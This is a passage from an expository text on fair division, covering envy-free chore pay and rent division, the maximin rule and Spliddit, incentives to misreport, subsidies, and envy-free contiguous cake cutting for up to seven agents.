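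| Cem, timetable | Minutes | Timetable pays at least 10 more than minutes |
| Cem, timetable | Marking | Marking pays at most 60 more than timetable |

In this example, comparing marking with the timetable adds no further limits. We can set the pay for marking anywhere from 30 to 70 above the pay for minutes, and the pay for the timetable anywhere from 10 to 40 above it.

Suppose we choose 50 and 20, so that the total would be 70 if minutes paid nothing. The budget is 310, so we add 80 to the pay for each chore and get 80, 130 and 100. Adding the same amount to every chore doesn't change anyone's preferences. Each agent is now 60 ahead on their own chore. Ana would be only 40 ahead on either of the other chores, Ben would be 40 ahead on minutes and 20 ahead on the timetable, and Cem would be 50 ahead on minutes and 30 ahead on marking.

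Whoever does the marking must get at least 30 more than whoever takes the minutes, and whoever does the timetable must get at least 10 more. If the budget is below 40, the person taking the minutes therefore has to pay. With a budget of 10, envy-free pay could be −10 for the minutes, 20 for marking and 0 for the timetable.

### Which envy-free pay should we choose?

All of the following ways to divide the 310 are envy-free.

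| Aim | Minutes | Marking | Timetable | Ana, Ben and Cem are ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 80 | 130 | 100 | 60, 60, 60 |
| Highest possible minimum pay | 90 | 120 | 100 | 70, 50, 60 |
| Best for Ben | 76⅔ | 146⅔ | 86⅔ | 56⅔, 76⅔, 46⅔ |
| Best for Cem | 80 | 110 | 120 | 60, 40, 80 |

*Bidding for envy-freeness* (Haake, Raith and Su, 2002) gives a procedure that people can carry out without a computer once they know the cheapest assignment. For chores, we first pay each agent their cost for the chore they are assigned. We then compensate anyone who is envious and share out what is left. In our example, nobody is envious when the pay is 20, 70 and 40, so each agent gets a third of the remaining 180, which again brings the pay to 80, 130 and 100.

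Compensation is needed if, for example, the minutes cost Ana 55 instead of 20. In the cheapest assignment, Cem then does the minutes, Ana does the timetable, and Ben still does the marking.

| Step | Minutes (Cem) | Marking (Ben) | Timetable (Ana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay each agent their cost | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| Compensate Cem, who envies Ana by 20 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Compensate Ben, who now envies Cem by 10 | 50 | 80 | 60 |
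| Share out the remaining 120 equally | 90 | 120 | 100 |

Ana ends up 40 ahead, Ben 50 and Cem 60. The procedure uses the smallest total compensation that removes all envy, in this case 30.

Sharing the remainder equally also makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible among all envy-free solutions. If an envy-free solution leaves every agent at least m ahead, we can take m from each without making anyone envious or paying anyone less than their cost. The remaining pay must therefore exceed the agents' costs by at least the minimum compensation, which is 30 here. So m is at most a third of 310 − 160 − 30, or 40, which is what Ana receives.

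### The maximin rule and Spliddit

Gal and colleagues' rule for rent has the same aim. Their maximin solution is an envy-free solution that makes the worst-off tenant's gain as large as possible, where a tenant's gain is the value of their room minus its rent. A computer can find it quickly by choosing an assignment of rooms with the highest total value and then solving a linear programme for the rents.

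Three tenants who share a rent of $3 illustrate the need for a rule for choosing among envy-free divisions. Each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. If each gets the room they value and one tenant pays the whole rent, nobody is envious, because the tenant who pays has no use for the free rooms. The maximin solution charges each of them $1.

Gal and colleagues prove that the maximin solution also minimizes the gap between the best-off and worst-off tenants. In a maximin solution, a chain of tenants connects each tenant to a worst-off one, and each tenant in the chain is indifferent between their own room and the next tenant's. If some tenants had no such chain, we could raise their rents slightly and lower everyone else's, which would help the worst-off without causing envy.

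Suppose we raise the best-off tenant's rent. To prevent envy, we must raise the next tenant's rent by at least as much, and so on along the chain to a worst-off tenant. That tenant also loses at least as much, so the gap between the two can't shrink.

The converse is false, as a real case from Spliddit, a free website for fair division, shows. Three tenants shared a rent of $2,935, and they valued the rooms as follows:

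| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1 | 2,227 | 708 | 0 |
| Tenant 2 | 258 | 1,378 | 1,299 |
| Tenant 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 935 |

Each tenant gets the room with their own number. The maximin rents are about $1,813, $600 and $521, which leave the tenants ahead by about $414, $778 and $414. Rents of about $1,571, $722 and $643 are also envy-free and leave the same $364 gap between the best-off and worst-off tenants, but the worst-off tenant is then only $292 ahead.

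Spliddit launched in November 2014. It first used a method by Abdulkadiroğlu, Sönmez and Ünver that works like an auction, raising the rents of rooms that too many people want and lowering the others. It switched to the maximin rule in April 2015. By July 2017, the site had more than 100,000 users, who had created 27,344 rent problems. It closed in 2022, according to *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024).

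Users' values for the rooms had to add up to the total rent. Even so, a negative rent may be unavoidable with four tenants. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, the total rent is 100 and nobody puts any value on the fourth room:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1 | 36 | 34 | 30 | 0 |
| Tenant 2 | 31 | 36 | 33 | 0 |
| Tenant 3 | 34 | 30 | 36 | 0 |
| Tenant 4 | 32 | 33 | 35 | 0 |

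The best assignment gives each tenant the room with their own number. If room 4 were free, tenant 4 would avoid envy only if the other rooms cost exactly 32, 33 and 35, but tenant 3 would then prefer room 1. To avoid envy, the other tenants therefore have to pay tenant 4 at least 0.25. Spliddit first looked for rents of zero or more and allowed negative rents only when there was no alternative. Gal and colleagues found that such cases were extremely rare.

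### Do people prefer the maximin solution?

Gal and colleagues tested the maximin rule on about 1,300 problems that groups of two to four people submitted to Spliddit in 2015. They compared the maximin rents with rents computed only to be envy-free. On average, the maximin rule reduced the gap between the best-off and worst-off tenants by 9% of the total rent and increased the worst-off tenant's gain by 4% of the rent.

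The researchers also emailed 344 Spliddit users, of whom 46 took part in a study for $10 each. Each participant saw two solutions to their own household's problem, in random order. Both assigned the rooms the same way, but one used the maximin rents and the other arbitrary envy-free rents. The researchers changed the housemates' names and altered their values by up to 15% to protect their privacy.

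The participants rated, from 1 to 5, how happy they were with their own room and rent and how fair the solution was to the others. They rated the maximin solution significantly higher on both questions, in groups of two, three and four (p < 0.04). In the arbitrary solution, one participant, whom the paper calls Hugo, was ahead by $21, while his housemates were ahead by $186 and $825. He wrote of that solution, "It looks like I am overpaying." In the maximin solution, all three were ahead by $344.

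This is good evidence that people care about more than envy, because both solutions were envy-free. But only 13% of those invited took part, and the alternative wasn't designed to be fair, so we can't tell whether people would prefer the maximin rule to another sensible one.

One such alternative, which resembles the highest minimum pay in our table, keeps the highest room rent as low as possible. Suppose the total rent is 1, one tenant values the two rooms at 1 and 0, and the other values both at ½. This rule charges ½ for each room, so the first tenant gains ½ and the second gains nothing. The maximin rule charges the first tenant ¾ and the second ¼, so both gain ¼. Gal and colleagues acknowledge that the first tenant may think it unfair to pay more just because the other has no preference.

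### Limits on pay and rent

A department may have a minimum rate of pay, and a tenant may be unable to afford more than a certain rent. *Fair Rent Division* (Gangam, Taherijam and Vazirani, 2025) gives efficient algorithms that find an envy-free solution within such limits or prove that none exists.

To handle limits on the rent of individual rooms, they start with any envy-free rents and adjust them gradually, following the chains of indifference. The same method works for pay. Suppose no chore may pay less than 95. With pay of 90, 120 and 100, Ben and Cem are both indifferent between their own chores and the minutes, so we can't raise the pay for the minutes without raising the pay for the other chores by at least as much. Paying 95 for the minutes would therefore require a budget of at least 325.

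There may also be no envy-free solution that the tenants can afford. If two tenants share a rent of 1,000 and both value one room at 800 and the other at 200, the only envy-free rents are 800 and 200. If neither can pay more than 600, they have to accept some envy.

Gangam and colleagues let each tenant set a different rent limit for each room, whereas earlier work gave each tenant only one limit. An ordinary linear programme can handle a limit on a room's rent, but not one that depends on who gets the room, because several assignments may tie for best and the tenants may be able to afford only some of them.

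*Multi-Apartment Rent Division* considers people who haven't yet chosen which flat to rent. An envy-free solution for each flat doesn't settle which flat they should take, so they need an additional standard of fairness.

### Can agents gain by exaggerating?

All of these rules rely on the costs that the agents report. Suppose we use the maximin rule and Ana reports a cost of 40 for the minutes, when her true cost is 20. She still gets the minutes, because that assignment has a total reported cost of 150 and the next cheapest has 160. But her pay rises from 80 to 90, while Ben's falls from 130 to 120 and the third agent's stays at 100. After her true cost, Ana is 70 ahead instead of 60.

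If she goes too far and says 55, we get the case in which Cem needed compensation. The pay is again 90, 120 and 100, but Ana has to draw up the timetable. She is only 40 ahead and envies Cem, who is paid 90 for minutes that would cost her 20.

Ana can raise her pay without misrepresenting which chores she prefers. If she adds 30 to her cost for every chore, the maximin rule raises her pay for the minutes to 90. Spliddit prevented this kind of exaggeration by requiring everyone's values to have the same total.

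Svensson's theorem on wages implies that no pay rule that always spends exactly the budget and avoids envy can remove the problem. For example, suppose Ana and Ben divide 100 between cleaning and accounts. Ana is indifferent between the two chores when cleaning pays 70, and Ben is indifferent when it pays 40. To avoid envy, Ben must do the cleaning for between 40 and 70.

If a rule sets the pay for cleaning below 70, say at 55, Ben can claim to be indifferent at 60. He still does the cleaning, but it must pay at least 60. If the rule sets the pay at 70, Ana can claim to be indifferent at 50. Ben still does the cleaning, but it can pay at most 50, so Ana gets at least 50 for the accounts instead of 30.

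Truthful rules are possible if we drop one of the requirements. If the total pay can vary, we can set a maximum payment for each chore and pay as much as these limits and envy-freeness allow. With a maximum of 100, Ana and Ben would each earn 100, and neither could do better by lying.

If some envy is acceptable, we can find an envy-free solution, arrange the agents in a circle and shift everyone's chore and pay by the same random number of places. Each agent is equally likely to get each chore, and the average pay is always the same, so nobody can expect to gain by lying. But the result is guaranteed to be envy-free only with probability 1/n, and no rule that removes the incentive to lie in this way can guarantee a higher probability.

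Gal and colleagues argue that lying matters little in rent division, because most users don't know how the algorithm works and would need a good estimate of their housemates' values to gain from lying. They didn't test this. The argument seems less convincing for coworkers who divide the same chores every year and can learn what the others report.

### Several chores each, with money from outside

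So far, each agent has done one chore and the budget has been fixed. Now suppose agents may do any number of chores, including none, and someone outside the group pays them. How much money is enough to remove all envy?

Some allocations cause envy that no payments can remove. In *Fair Division with Subsidy*, Halpern and Shah give an example in which Alice values a ring at $100 and Bob at $150. If Alice gets the ring, Bob needs at least $150 to stop envying her, but she would then envy him. If Bob gets the ring, paying Alice any amount from $100 to $150 leaves neither envious.

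Halpern and Shah proved that payments can remove envy if and only if the agents can't lower their total cost by exchanging whole bundles of chores. This is the rule about cheapest assignments, applied to bundles instead of single chores.

They also showed how to find the smallest payments. If nobody is paid for the minutes, marking and timetable, Ben envies Ana by 30 and Cem envies her by 10. Ana envies neither of them, so the smallest payments are 0 to Ana, 30 to Ben and 10 to Cem. These total 40, the smallest budget we found earlier.

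In larger groups, the pay differences needed to prevent envy can add up along a chain of agents. If Dana must get at least 5 more than Eli, and Eli at least 3 more than Fay, then Dana must get at least 8 more than Fay. An agent's smallest payment is the largest total along any chain that starts with them, or 0 if no chain has a positive total.

To compare the money needed in different problems, researchers use units in which no chore costs anyone more than 1. Suppose n agents share n − 1 chores that each cost everyone exactly 1. At least one agent gets no chores, and an agent with k chores must be paid at least k more than that agent. The payments therefore total at least n − 1.

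A total payment of n − 1 is always enough if each agent's cost for a bundle is the sum of the costs of its chores. One method allocates the chores in rounds, and Lu, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) use it as a building block in *Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores*. We first add imaginary chores that cost nothing until the number of chores is a multiple of n. In each round, every agent gets one of the remaining chores, chosen so that the total cost of the round is as low as possible.

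To see why this works, suppose that in some round each agent in a chain takes the next agent's chore, and the last agent takes the chore they will get in the following round. This can't lower the round's total cost, so the envy the round adds along the chain is at most the increase in the last agent's cost from this round to the next. In the final round, the last agent takes the first agent's chore instead. When we add up the rounds, the increases cancel, leaving only the last agent's cost for one chore at the end minus their cost for one at the beginning. The total envy along any chain is therefore at most 1, and no agent needs a payment of more than 1. We can also reduce all payments equally until someone gets nothing, which leaves a total of at most n − 1.

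Lu and colleagues prove that the same limits hold when some agents like an item that others dislike, such as cooking or a late shift. This case is harder because the usual methods treat an item as good for every agent or bad for every agent. Lu and colleagues combine items into bundles that at least one agent likes. They also control the envy along whole chains of agents, because envy limited to one item between each pair can still build up to n − 1 along a chain.

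### When one chore affects the cost of another

The cost of a chore may depend on what else the agent is doing. Someone already on call, for example, may not mind dealing with another incident. In *Envy-Free Chore Allocation with Unit Subsidies under Negative Dichotomous Valuations*, Sarkar and Sadhukhan (2026) study agents for whom each additional chore costs either 0 or 1, depending on the chores they already have. They prove that paying each agent either 0 or 1 is enough, again with a total of at most n − 1.

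A similar result for desirable items is proved by handing them out one at a time, but this can fail for chores. Sarkar and Sadhukhan instead start with an envy-free allocation that leaves at most n − 1 chores unassigned. They give each of these to a different agent, then follow chains of indifference to find who must be paid.

Less is known about more general costs. Sarkar and Sadhukhan report that if each additional chore can add any amount from 0 to 1 to an agent's cost, earlier work by Kawase and colleagues guarantees a total payment of at most n(n − 1)/2. A 2026 result by Dupré la Tour and Suzuki lowers this bound to a constant times n^(3/2)√(log n), but doesn't show how to find the allocation. No one yet knows whether the total can always be kept within a fixed multiple of n.

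Proportionality requires less money than envy-freeness because an agent needs to be paid only if their chores cost them more than their fair share of the total cost, regardless of what others are paid. If four agents share two chores that each cost 1, each agent's fair share is ½. Paying ½ to each of the two agents who do a chore makes the division proportional, but removing envy requires paying each of them 1.

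*Proportional and Pareto-Optimal Allocation of Chores with Subsidy* (Garg, Sharma and Wu, 2025) reports that a subsidy of n/4 is always enough for proportionality when costs add up and the agents have equal responsibilities. For unequal responsibilities, the paper gives an allocation that needs a subsidy of at most n/3 − 1/6. This allocation is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other allocation of the chores would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

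Pareto optimality is harder to combine with envy-freeness. Garg and colleagues say it is unclear whether a total payment of at most a fixed multiple of n is always enough to achieve both. Sarkar and Sadhukhan show that Pareto optimality can conflict with the payment limit of 1 per agent when costs aren't additive. In their example, two agents have identical costs and each additional chore adds 0 or 1 to an agent's cost, but every Pareto-optimal allocation requires paying one of them at least 2.

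## How can a contiguous division be found for two to five agents?

No procedure can find an exactly envy-free contiguous division for three or more agents with finitely many questions. One alternative is to let the agents move knives continuously, which is like answering infinitely many questions. Another is to look for an ε-envy-free division, in which nobody values another agent's piece at more than ε above their own. Checking a fine grid of cuts would find one, but there are much faster methods for up to five agents.

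### A sword and three knives

*How to Cut a Cake Fairly* (Stromquist, 1980) describes a procedure for three agents. A referee moves a sword slowly from left to right over the cake. Each agent holds a knife over the point that divides the cake to the right of the sword into two parts they like equally, and adjusts the knife as the sword moves. An agent shouts "cut" as soon as they like the piece to the left of the sword as much as the better of the other two pieces. The referee then cuts at the sword and at the middle knife.

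The agent who shouted takes the left piece and envies nobody. The other two hadn't shouted, so each still likes one of the right-hand pieces at least as much as the left piece. They can also share those two pieces without a dispute:

- The agent whose knife is nearest the sword likes the centre piece at least as much as the right piece, because the cut is at or beyond their halfway point.
- The agent whose knife is farthest from the sword likes the right piece at least as much as the centre piece.
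- The agent with the middle knife likes both equally.

So whichever agent shouts, the other two can each take a piece they like best. Someone must shout before the sword reaches the right-hand end, because at that point the left piece would be the whole cake.

When Alice, Betty and Cem use this procedure, Alice always has the middle knife. Cem shouts first, when the sword is at about 0.244, and the second cut is at 0.622. Cem takes the left piece, Alice the centre and Betty the right.

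Brânzei and Nisan (2017), in *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting*, show that questions to the agents can replace all the known moving-knife procedures, with as small an error as we like. *Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting* (2017) explains how to do this with a binary search for the point where someone first shouts. We put the sword halfway across the cake, ask the agents where their knives would be, and check whether anyone would have shouted by then. If so, we search the left half in the same way, and otherwise the right half.

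Stromquist wrote that the procedure "does not generalize to larger n". *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents* (Hollender and Rubinstein, 2023) reports that later moving-knife procedures for four agents used 11 cuts and then five. With that many cuts, some agents could get more than one interval.

### The main-cut method

In November 2026, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues published a method for two to five agents. We first assume that an interval is always worth strictly more than any smaller interval inside it.

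With three agents, we choose a position m for the main cut and set aside the piece from m to 1. Each agent marks the point that divides the cake from 0 to m into two pieces they like equally. We put the inner cut at the middle mark. Two or more agents then like the left piece at least as much as the centre piece, and two or more like the centre piece at least as much as the left. Any two of the three agents can therefore take one of these pieces each without envying each other.

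We still have to choose m so that the third agent is happy with the remainder. For each agent, we subtract the value of the better inner piece from the value of the remainder, and take the largest of the three results. This maximum changes continuously as m moves. It is positive at m = 0, where the remainder is the whole cake, and negative at m = 1, where the remainder is empty. It is therefore zero somewhere in between, by the intermediate value theorem.

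At that position, nobody prefers the remainder to both inner pieces, but at least one agent likes it as much as the better inner piece. We give that agent the remainder, and the other two share the inner pieces, so nobody envies anyone.

The proof uses only the intermediate value theorem, first to show that each agent has a halfway mark and then to find m. It doesn't need Sperner's lemma or a fixed-point theorem. For three agents, it is in effect the mirror image of Stromquist's procedure, with a search in place of the moving sword.

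For Alice, Betty and Cem, whose value densities are 1, 2x and 2(1 − x), the halfway marks are as follows:

- Alice's mark is at m/2.
- Betty's is at m/√2, which is further to the right.
- Cem's is to the left of Alice's, because he prefers the left side of the cake.

The inner cut is therefore always at m/2. As m moves to the right, the agents stop preferring the remainder one by one.

| Main cut | Inner cut | Who prefers the remainder |
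|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | Alice, Betty and Cem |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Alice and Betty |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | Betty |
| 0.756 | 0.378 | Nobody, but Betty likes it as much as the centre piece |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | Nobody |

Betty is the last to change her mind. She values the remainder at 1 − m² and the centre piece at 3m²/4, and these are equal when m = 2/√7, or about 0.756. Cem takes the left piece, Alice the centre and Betty the right. The cuts are the same ones that Alice and Betty made when Cem was away.

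A computer can find m by repeated halving. Seven steps narrow m to between 0.75 and 0.758. If we stop there and cut at 0.379 and 0.758, Betty envies Alice by only about 0.005.

With two agents, there is no inner cut, and m is simply the halfway mark further to the right.

### Why four agents need a gap

With four agents, we need three main pieces that any three agents can share. We might put two of these pieces to the left of the main cut and start the third at the main cut, leaving the remainder at the right end.

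This doesn't work for every m. Suppose all four agents value the cake evenly and the main cut is at 0.9. The third piece is worth at most 0.1, while the better of the first two is worth at least 0.45. Nobody will take the third piece, so we can't use the previous argument, which needs a suitable set of main pieces at every position of the main cut.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues solve this by allowing a second unused interval. The first piece starts at 0 and grows to the right. The second ends at the main cut and grows to the left, so there can be a gap between them. The third starts at the main cut and grows to the right, so there can be another gap after it. We make the pieces as long as possible while ensuring that any three agents can still share them. The pieces stop growing when one side of the main cut is full, so at most one gap remains.

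Suppose Dora, who values the cake evenly, joins Alice, Betty and Cem. We can make the three main pieces equally long, because Cem likes the first best, Betty likes the third best, and Alice and Dora are happy with any of them. If the main cut is at 0.9, each main piece has length 0.1, and the gap on the left runs from 0.1 to 0.8. If the main cut is at about 0.535, there is no gap on the left, and the cuts are at 0.267, 0.535 and 0.802. Betty then likes the remainder as much as the third piece, so she takes it. Cem, Alice and Dora take the other pieces, in that order, from left to right.

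### From four agents to five

For five agents, we add a fourth main piece that ends at 1 and grows to the left. The gap on the right is now between the third and fourth pieces:

```
0                        m                         1
| piece 1 | gap | piece 2 | piece 3 | gap | piece 4 |
```

We again make the main pieces as long as possible, this time while ensuring that any four agents can share them. The conditions of the leaving-agent theorem then hold, except that the main pieces may not cover the whole cake.

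Suppose Emil, who also values the cake evenly, joins the group. The main pieces can again have equal lengths.

| Main cut | Length of each main piece | Left gap | Right gap | Who prefers the right gap to every other interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.8 | Everyone |
| 0.35 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.3 | Everyone except Cem |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Nobody, but Alice, Dora and Emil like it equally well |
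| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | Nobody |

As the main cut moves from 0 to 1, the right gap shrinks from the whole cake, which every agent prefers, to an empty piece, which no agent prefers. So at some position in between, no agent strictly prefers the right gap to all the other intervals, but at least one likes it as much as their favourite among them.

This agent's favourite can't be empty, so the right gap has some length. The left gap must therefore be empty. We give the right gap to this agent, and the other four share the main pieces without envy. The five pieces cover the whole cake.

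In the example, this happens at 0.4, and each piece is a fifth of the cake. Cem takes the first piece and Betty the last. Alice, Dora and Emil take the other three in any order.

### Why suitable main pieces exist

The proof that suitable main pieces exist uses weights, as Gale's does. Each of the five agents divides one unit of weight among the four main pieces in proportion to 2^(5v/δ), where v is the agent's value for the piece and δ is the envy allowed. When δ is small, nearly all of an agent's weight goes to their favourite pieces. If each piece has a total weight of 5/4, any four of the agents can share the pieces with envy of at most δ.

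Making one piece longer increases its weight and reduces the weight of the others. So if we fix the lengths of the first three pieces, exactly one length gives the fourth piece a weight of 5/4. (For this step, we imagine extra cake beyond the ends.) We can then adjust the third piece until its weight is also 5/4, while changing the fourth to keep its weight fixed. We do the same with the second piece. The total weight is 5, so the first piece also has a weight of 5/4.

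This proof needs only the intermediate value theorem because it finds the lengths one at a time, whereas Gale's proof looks for all the cuts at once and needs Brouwer's theorem. As we make the first piece longer, the other three grow until there is no room on one side of the main cut. Letting δ shrink to zero then removes the remaining envy among the agents who share the main pieces.

The main pieces must also change continuously when we move the main cut. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove this by showing that each position of the main cut has only one suitable set of lengths. Suppose there were two, and some number k of the pieces were longer in the first set than in the second. Not all the pieces can be longer, because there is no room.

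In the second set, at least k + 1 agents must have a favourite among these k pieces, because otherwise the remaining agents couldn't fill them after one of those agents left. These k pieces are worth more in the first set than in the second, and the others are worth no more, so in the first set the k + 1 agents want only these k pieces. That leaves at most 4 − k agents for the other 4 − k pieces. If one of these 4 − k agents leaves, the rest can't fill the other pieces, which is a contradiction.

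Each main piece has one fixed end, either at an end of the cake or at the main cut, so making one piece longer never moves another. This seems to be why the method stops at five agents, since only four main pieces can be placed this way and six agents would need five.

### How many questions does it take?

In a value query, an agent reports what an interval is worth. The Robertson–Webb model also allows cut queries, in which an agent reports where an interval must end to have a given value. For a fixed number of agents, the number of queries in a brute-force search grows like a power of 1/ε. With the methods above, it grows only like a power of log(1/ε), so each extra digit of accuracy adds relatively few queries.

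With two agents, one binary search for the main cut takes about log(1/ε) value queries. With three agents, each position of the main cut requires another binary search for the inner cut, so the total is about log²(1/ε).

With five agents, searching for the main cut and each of the four lengths in the same way would require five nested searches and about log⁵(1/ε) queries. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues reduce this to log³(1/ε). They draw a line between each agent and each of that agent's favourite main pieces. When the lengths are right, these lines connect all the agents and pieces, so some of the lines form a tree.

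If we knew the tree, we could choose a length for the first piece and work out the other lengths. For example, an agent with lines to the first and third pieces must like them equally, which determines the length of the third. If the resulting pieces don't fit, the first piece is too long. There are only 32,000 possible trees, however small ε is, so the algorithm can try them all.

The table shows the best upper bounds on the number of queries, up to a constant factor. Values are additive if an interval is worth the sum of its parts.

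| Agents | Monotone values, value queries only | Additive values, Robertson–Webb queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | log(1/ε) | 2, with no envy |
| 3 | log²(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| 4 | log³(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| 5 | log³(1/ε) | log²(1/ε) |

The bounds for value queries rely on three assumptions:

- Values are monotone, which means that a larger interval is never worth less than one inside it.
- We know a number L such that moving the ends of an interval changes its value by at most L times the total distance they move. The bounds in the table are for L = 1. For other values of L, we replace ε by ε/L.
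- We accept envy of up to ε.

The second assumption limits how much envy a small error in the cuts can cause, so it tells us when to stop.

Our earlier assumption that a larger interval is always worth strictly more is not essential. If it fails, we can replace each agent's value v by (1 − γ)v + γ × length, where γ is small. This changes the value of any interval by at most γ, so it adds at most 2γ to the envy.

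Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues disclose that they obtained the five-agent algorithm by interacting with ChatGPT 6 Astra on 30 and 31 October 2026, then spent several weeks simplifying and presenting it.

### Earlier methods for three and four agents

The main-cut method matches the earlier bounds for three and four agents with monotone values. Previous algorithms used one approach for three agents and a different one for four.

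For three agents, Deng, Qi and Saberi (2009), in *On the Complexity of Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, start with the Simmons–Su triangle. They repeatedly divide it into two regions and keep one whose boundary doors have a nonzero total, counting each door as plus or minus one depending on the direction in which its labels run. Such a region must contain a fully labelled small triangle.

Counting every door would take too long, so the algorithm divides the triangle only along lines where the length of the left or right piece is fixed. If the left piece is fixed and the other cut moves to the right, the centre piece grows and the right piece shrinks. Each agent's favourite piece can therefore change at most twice, from right to left to centre, and a binary search finds these changes.

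For four agents, Hollender and Rubinstein begin with four pieces that agent 1 likes equally. If the other three agents have different favourites, the division is already envy-free. Otherwise, at least two of them want the same piece. The cuts then move so that one of these conditions always holds:

- **Condition A:** Agent 1 has three equally good favourites, and at least two of the other agents like the fourth piece best.
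- **Condition B:** Agent 1 has two equally good favourites, and each of the remaining pieces is a favourite of at least two other agents.

Under condition A, the piece that the other agents want shrinks. Under condition B, agent 1's two favourites grow, while one of the other agents remains indifferent between the remaining two pieces. When one condition is about to fail, either the other condition holds or the division is envy-free. Agent 1's favourites become more valuable throughout, so the cuts can't return to an earlier arrangement and must end at an envy-free division.

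The algorithm uses binary search on the value of agent 1's favourites, rather than following the cuts along this path, and checks at each step whether some division with that value meets either condition. This takes about log³(1/ε) value queries. The result disproved a conjecture by Brânzei and Nisan that four agents would require at least on the order of 1/ε queries. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues report that all attempts to extend this approach to five agents failed.

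### Another algorithm for five agents

Mackenzie and Suzuki independently found a different algorithm for five agents and published it on 17 November 2026. The algorithm first makes sure that two agents are happy with the second and third pieces from the left, and then searches for a way to satisfy the other three.

The second piece grows to the right from the first cut, and the third grows to the left from the third cut. Each agent marks where the second piece would have to end, and where the third would have to start, to be as good as the best of the first, fourth and fifth pieces. The algorithm adjusts the cuts until the second-leftmost mark for the second piece meets the second-rightmost mark for the third, and puts the cut between the two pieces there. At least two agents are then willing to take each of these two pieces, and at most one agent insists on it. Two different agents can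 therefore take them, and each of the other three has a favourite among the remaining pieces.

This determines the second and third cuts once we choose the first and fourth. After rescaling, the possible choices form a square. At each point of the square, Mackenzie and Suzuki compare the number of agents assigned to each of the three remaining pieces with the target of one. The three differences sum to zero, so they give a point in a plane. With a small correction for the agents' other preferences, this point goes once around the centre as we go once around the edge of the square.

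The algorithm repeatedly halves the square and keeps a part whose boundary still winds around the centre. This approach combines the mapping degree with the method of Deng and colleagues. If the fourth cut stays fixed and the first moves to the right, the first piece grows, the fourth shrinks and the fifth stays the same. Each agent's preferences among these three pieces can then change only a few times, and binary searches find the changes. Once the remaining part is small enough, Hall's theorem gives an assignment of all five pieces with little envy.

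For monotone values, this takes about log³(L/ε) value queries. For additive values, it takes about log²(1/ε) Robertson–Webb queries, even if we don't know how concentrated the agents' values are. Mackenzie and Suzuki also reduce the bound for four agents with additive values from log²(1/ε) to log(1/ε).

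## How hard is it to find a contiguous division for more agents?

The methods for up to five agents accept a little envy because no finite procedure of value and cut questions can always find an exact contiguous division for three or more agents. Stromquist proved this, and it holds even if the number of questions has no fixed limit. He compares the task to guessing a real number when the only replies are "too high" and "too low", where we can get as close as we like but may never name the exact number.

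### Why the exact cuts stay out of reach

Stromquist's three agents with additive values, introduced earlier, have only one pair of envy-free cuts, x and y. At these cuts, agent 1's two favourites are the left and middle pieces, agent 2's are the middle and right, and agent 3's are the left and right. Each agent's value density stays between about 0.71 and 1.41 all along the cake. Any other pair of cuts causes envy:

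- If we only lengthen the middle piece, agents 1 and 2 both insist on it.
- If we only shorten the middle piece, nobody wants it.
- If we move both cuts to the right, agents 1 and 3 prefer the left piece to the right piece, so agent 2 would have to take the right piece. Agent 2 will do so only if the strip that the middle piece loses is worth at least twice the strip it gains. Because of the limits on density, the other agents must then value the gained strip at less than twice the lost one. They therefore prefer the left piece to the middle piece, and nobody takes the middle piece.

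Moving both cuts to the left fails for the same reason.

Suppose we choose the agents' values while the procedure is running. Whenever an answer would put a mark at exactly x or y, we slightly change the other two agents' values near x and y, which moves the only envy-free cuts. The answering agent's values stay the same and all earlier answers remain correct, so the answers so far are consistent with the change. If we make the changes smaller and smaller, the agents' values converge to a limit. For agents with those limiting values, the procedure never marks either of the envy-free cuts.

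Choosing the questions at random doesn't help, because a random procedure guarantees success only if every possible run succeeds. Trying all the rational numbers in turn doesn't help either, because the cuts may be irrational. For more than three agents, the proof uses a similar pattern, in which each agent has two favourite pieces and each piece is a favourite of two agents.

The theorem requires honest answers. Otherwise, each agent could mark the cake at a number whose digits encode all of their values. The last agent could then read the others' marks, work out an envy-free division privately and mark the cuts.

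### How fast the number of questions grows

If we accept envy of up to ε, finitely many queries are enough, and their number grows as ε shrinks. Mackenzie and Suzuki proved in November 2026 that the rate of growth changes sharply somewhere between five and seven agents. The table gives the number of Robertson–Webb queries for additive values, up to a constant factor that may depend on the number of agents.

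| Agents | Always enough | Minimum in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| 5 | log²(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| 6 | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| 7 or more | 1/ε | ε^(−1/3) |

For five agents, we can double the number of digits of accuracy by asking about four times as many questions. For seven or more agents, every three extra digits multiply the minimum number of questions by ten. For six agents, the gap between the known lower and upper bounds is so wide that the number of questions could grow in either way.

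The lower bound for seven agents holds even if every agent's value density stays between two positive constants, so it doesn't depend on values concentrated in a tiny part of the cake. It also holds for the average number of questions in a randomized procedure that succeeds at least two-thirds of the time on every cake.

### A path hidden in two curves

The proof of the lower bound begins with a search problem. There are N layers of N points each, and a hidden path visits one point in every layer. We know where the path starts and want to find where it ends. When we probe a point, we learn which points come just before and after it on the path, or that the path doesn't visit it.

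Following the path from layer to layer takes N − 1 probes, and no method does better in the worst case. If we jump ahead to a later layer, an opponent who makes up the path as we go can reply that the path misses the point we chose. After fewer than N − 1 probes, the path could still end at two or more points.

The next step turns the path into two curves in a square. A red curve goes from the bottom left corner to the top right, and a blue curve goes from the top left to the bottom right, so they must cross. Adler, Daskalakis and Demaine had asked how hard it is to find a crossing. *On Cutting Cakes and Crossing Curves* (Hollender, Maystre and Risse, 2026) showed how to route the curves so that a crossing reveals the end of a path.

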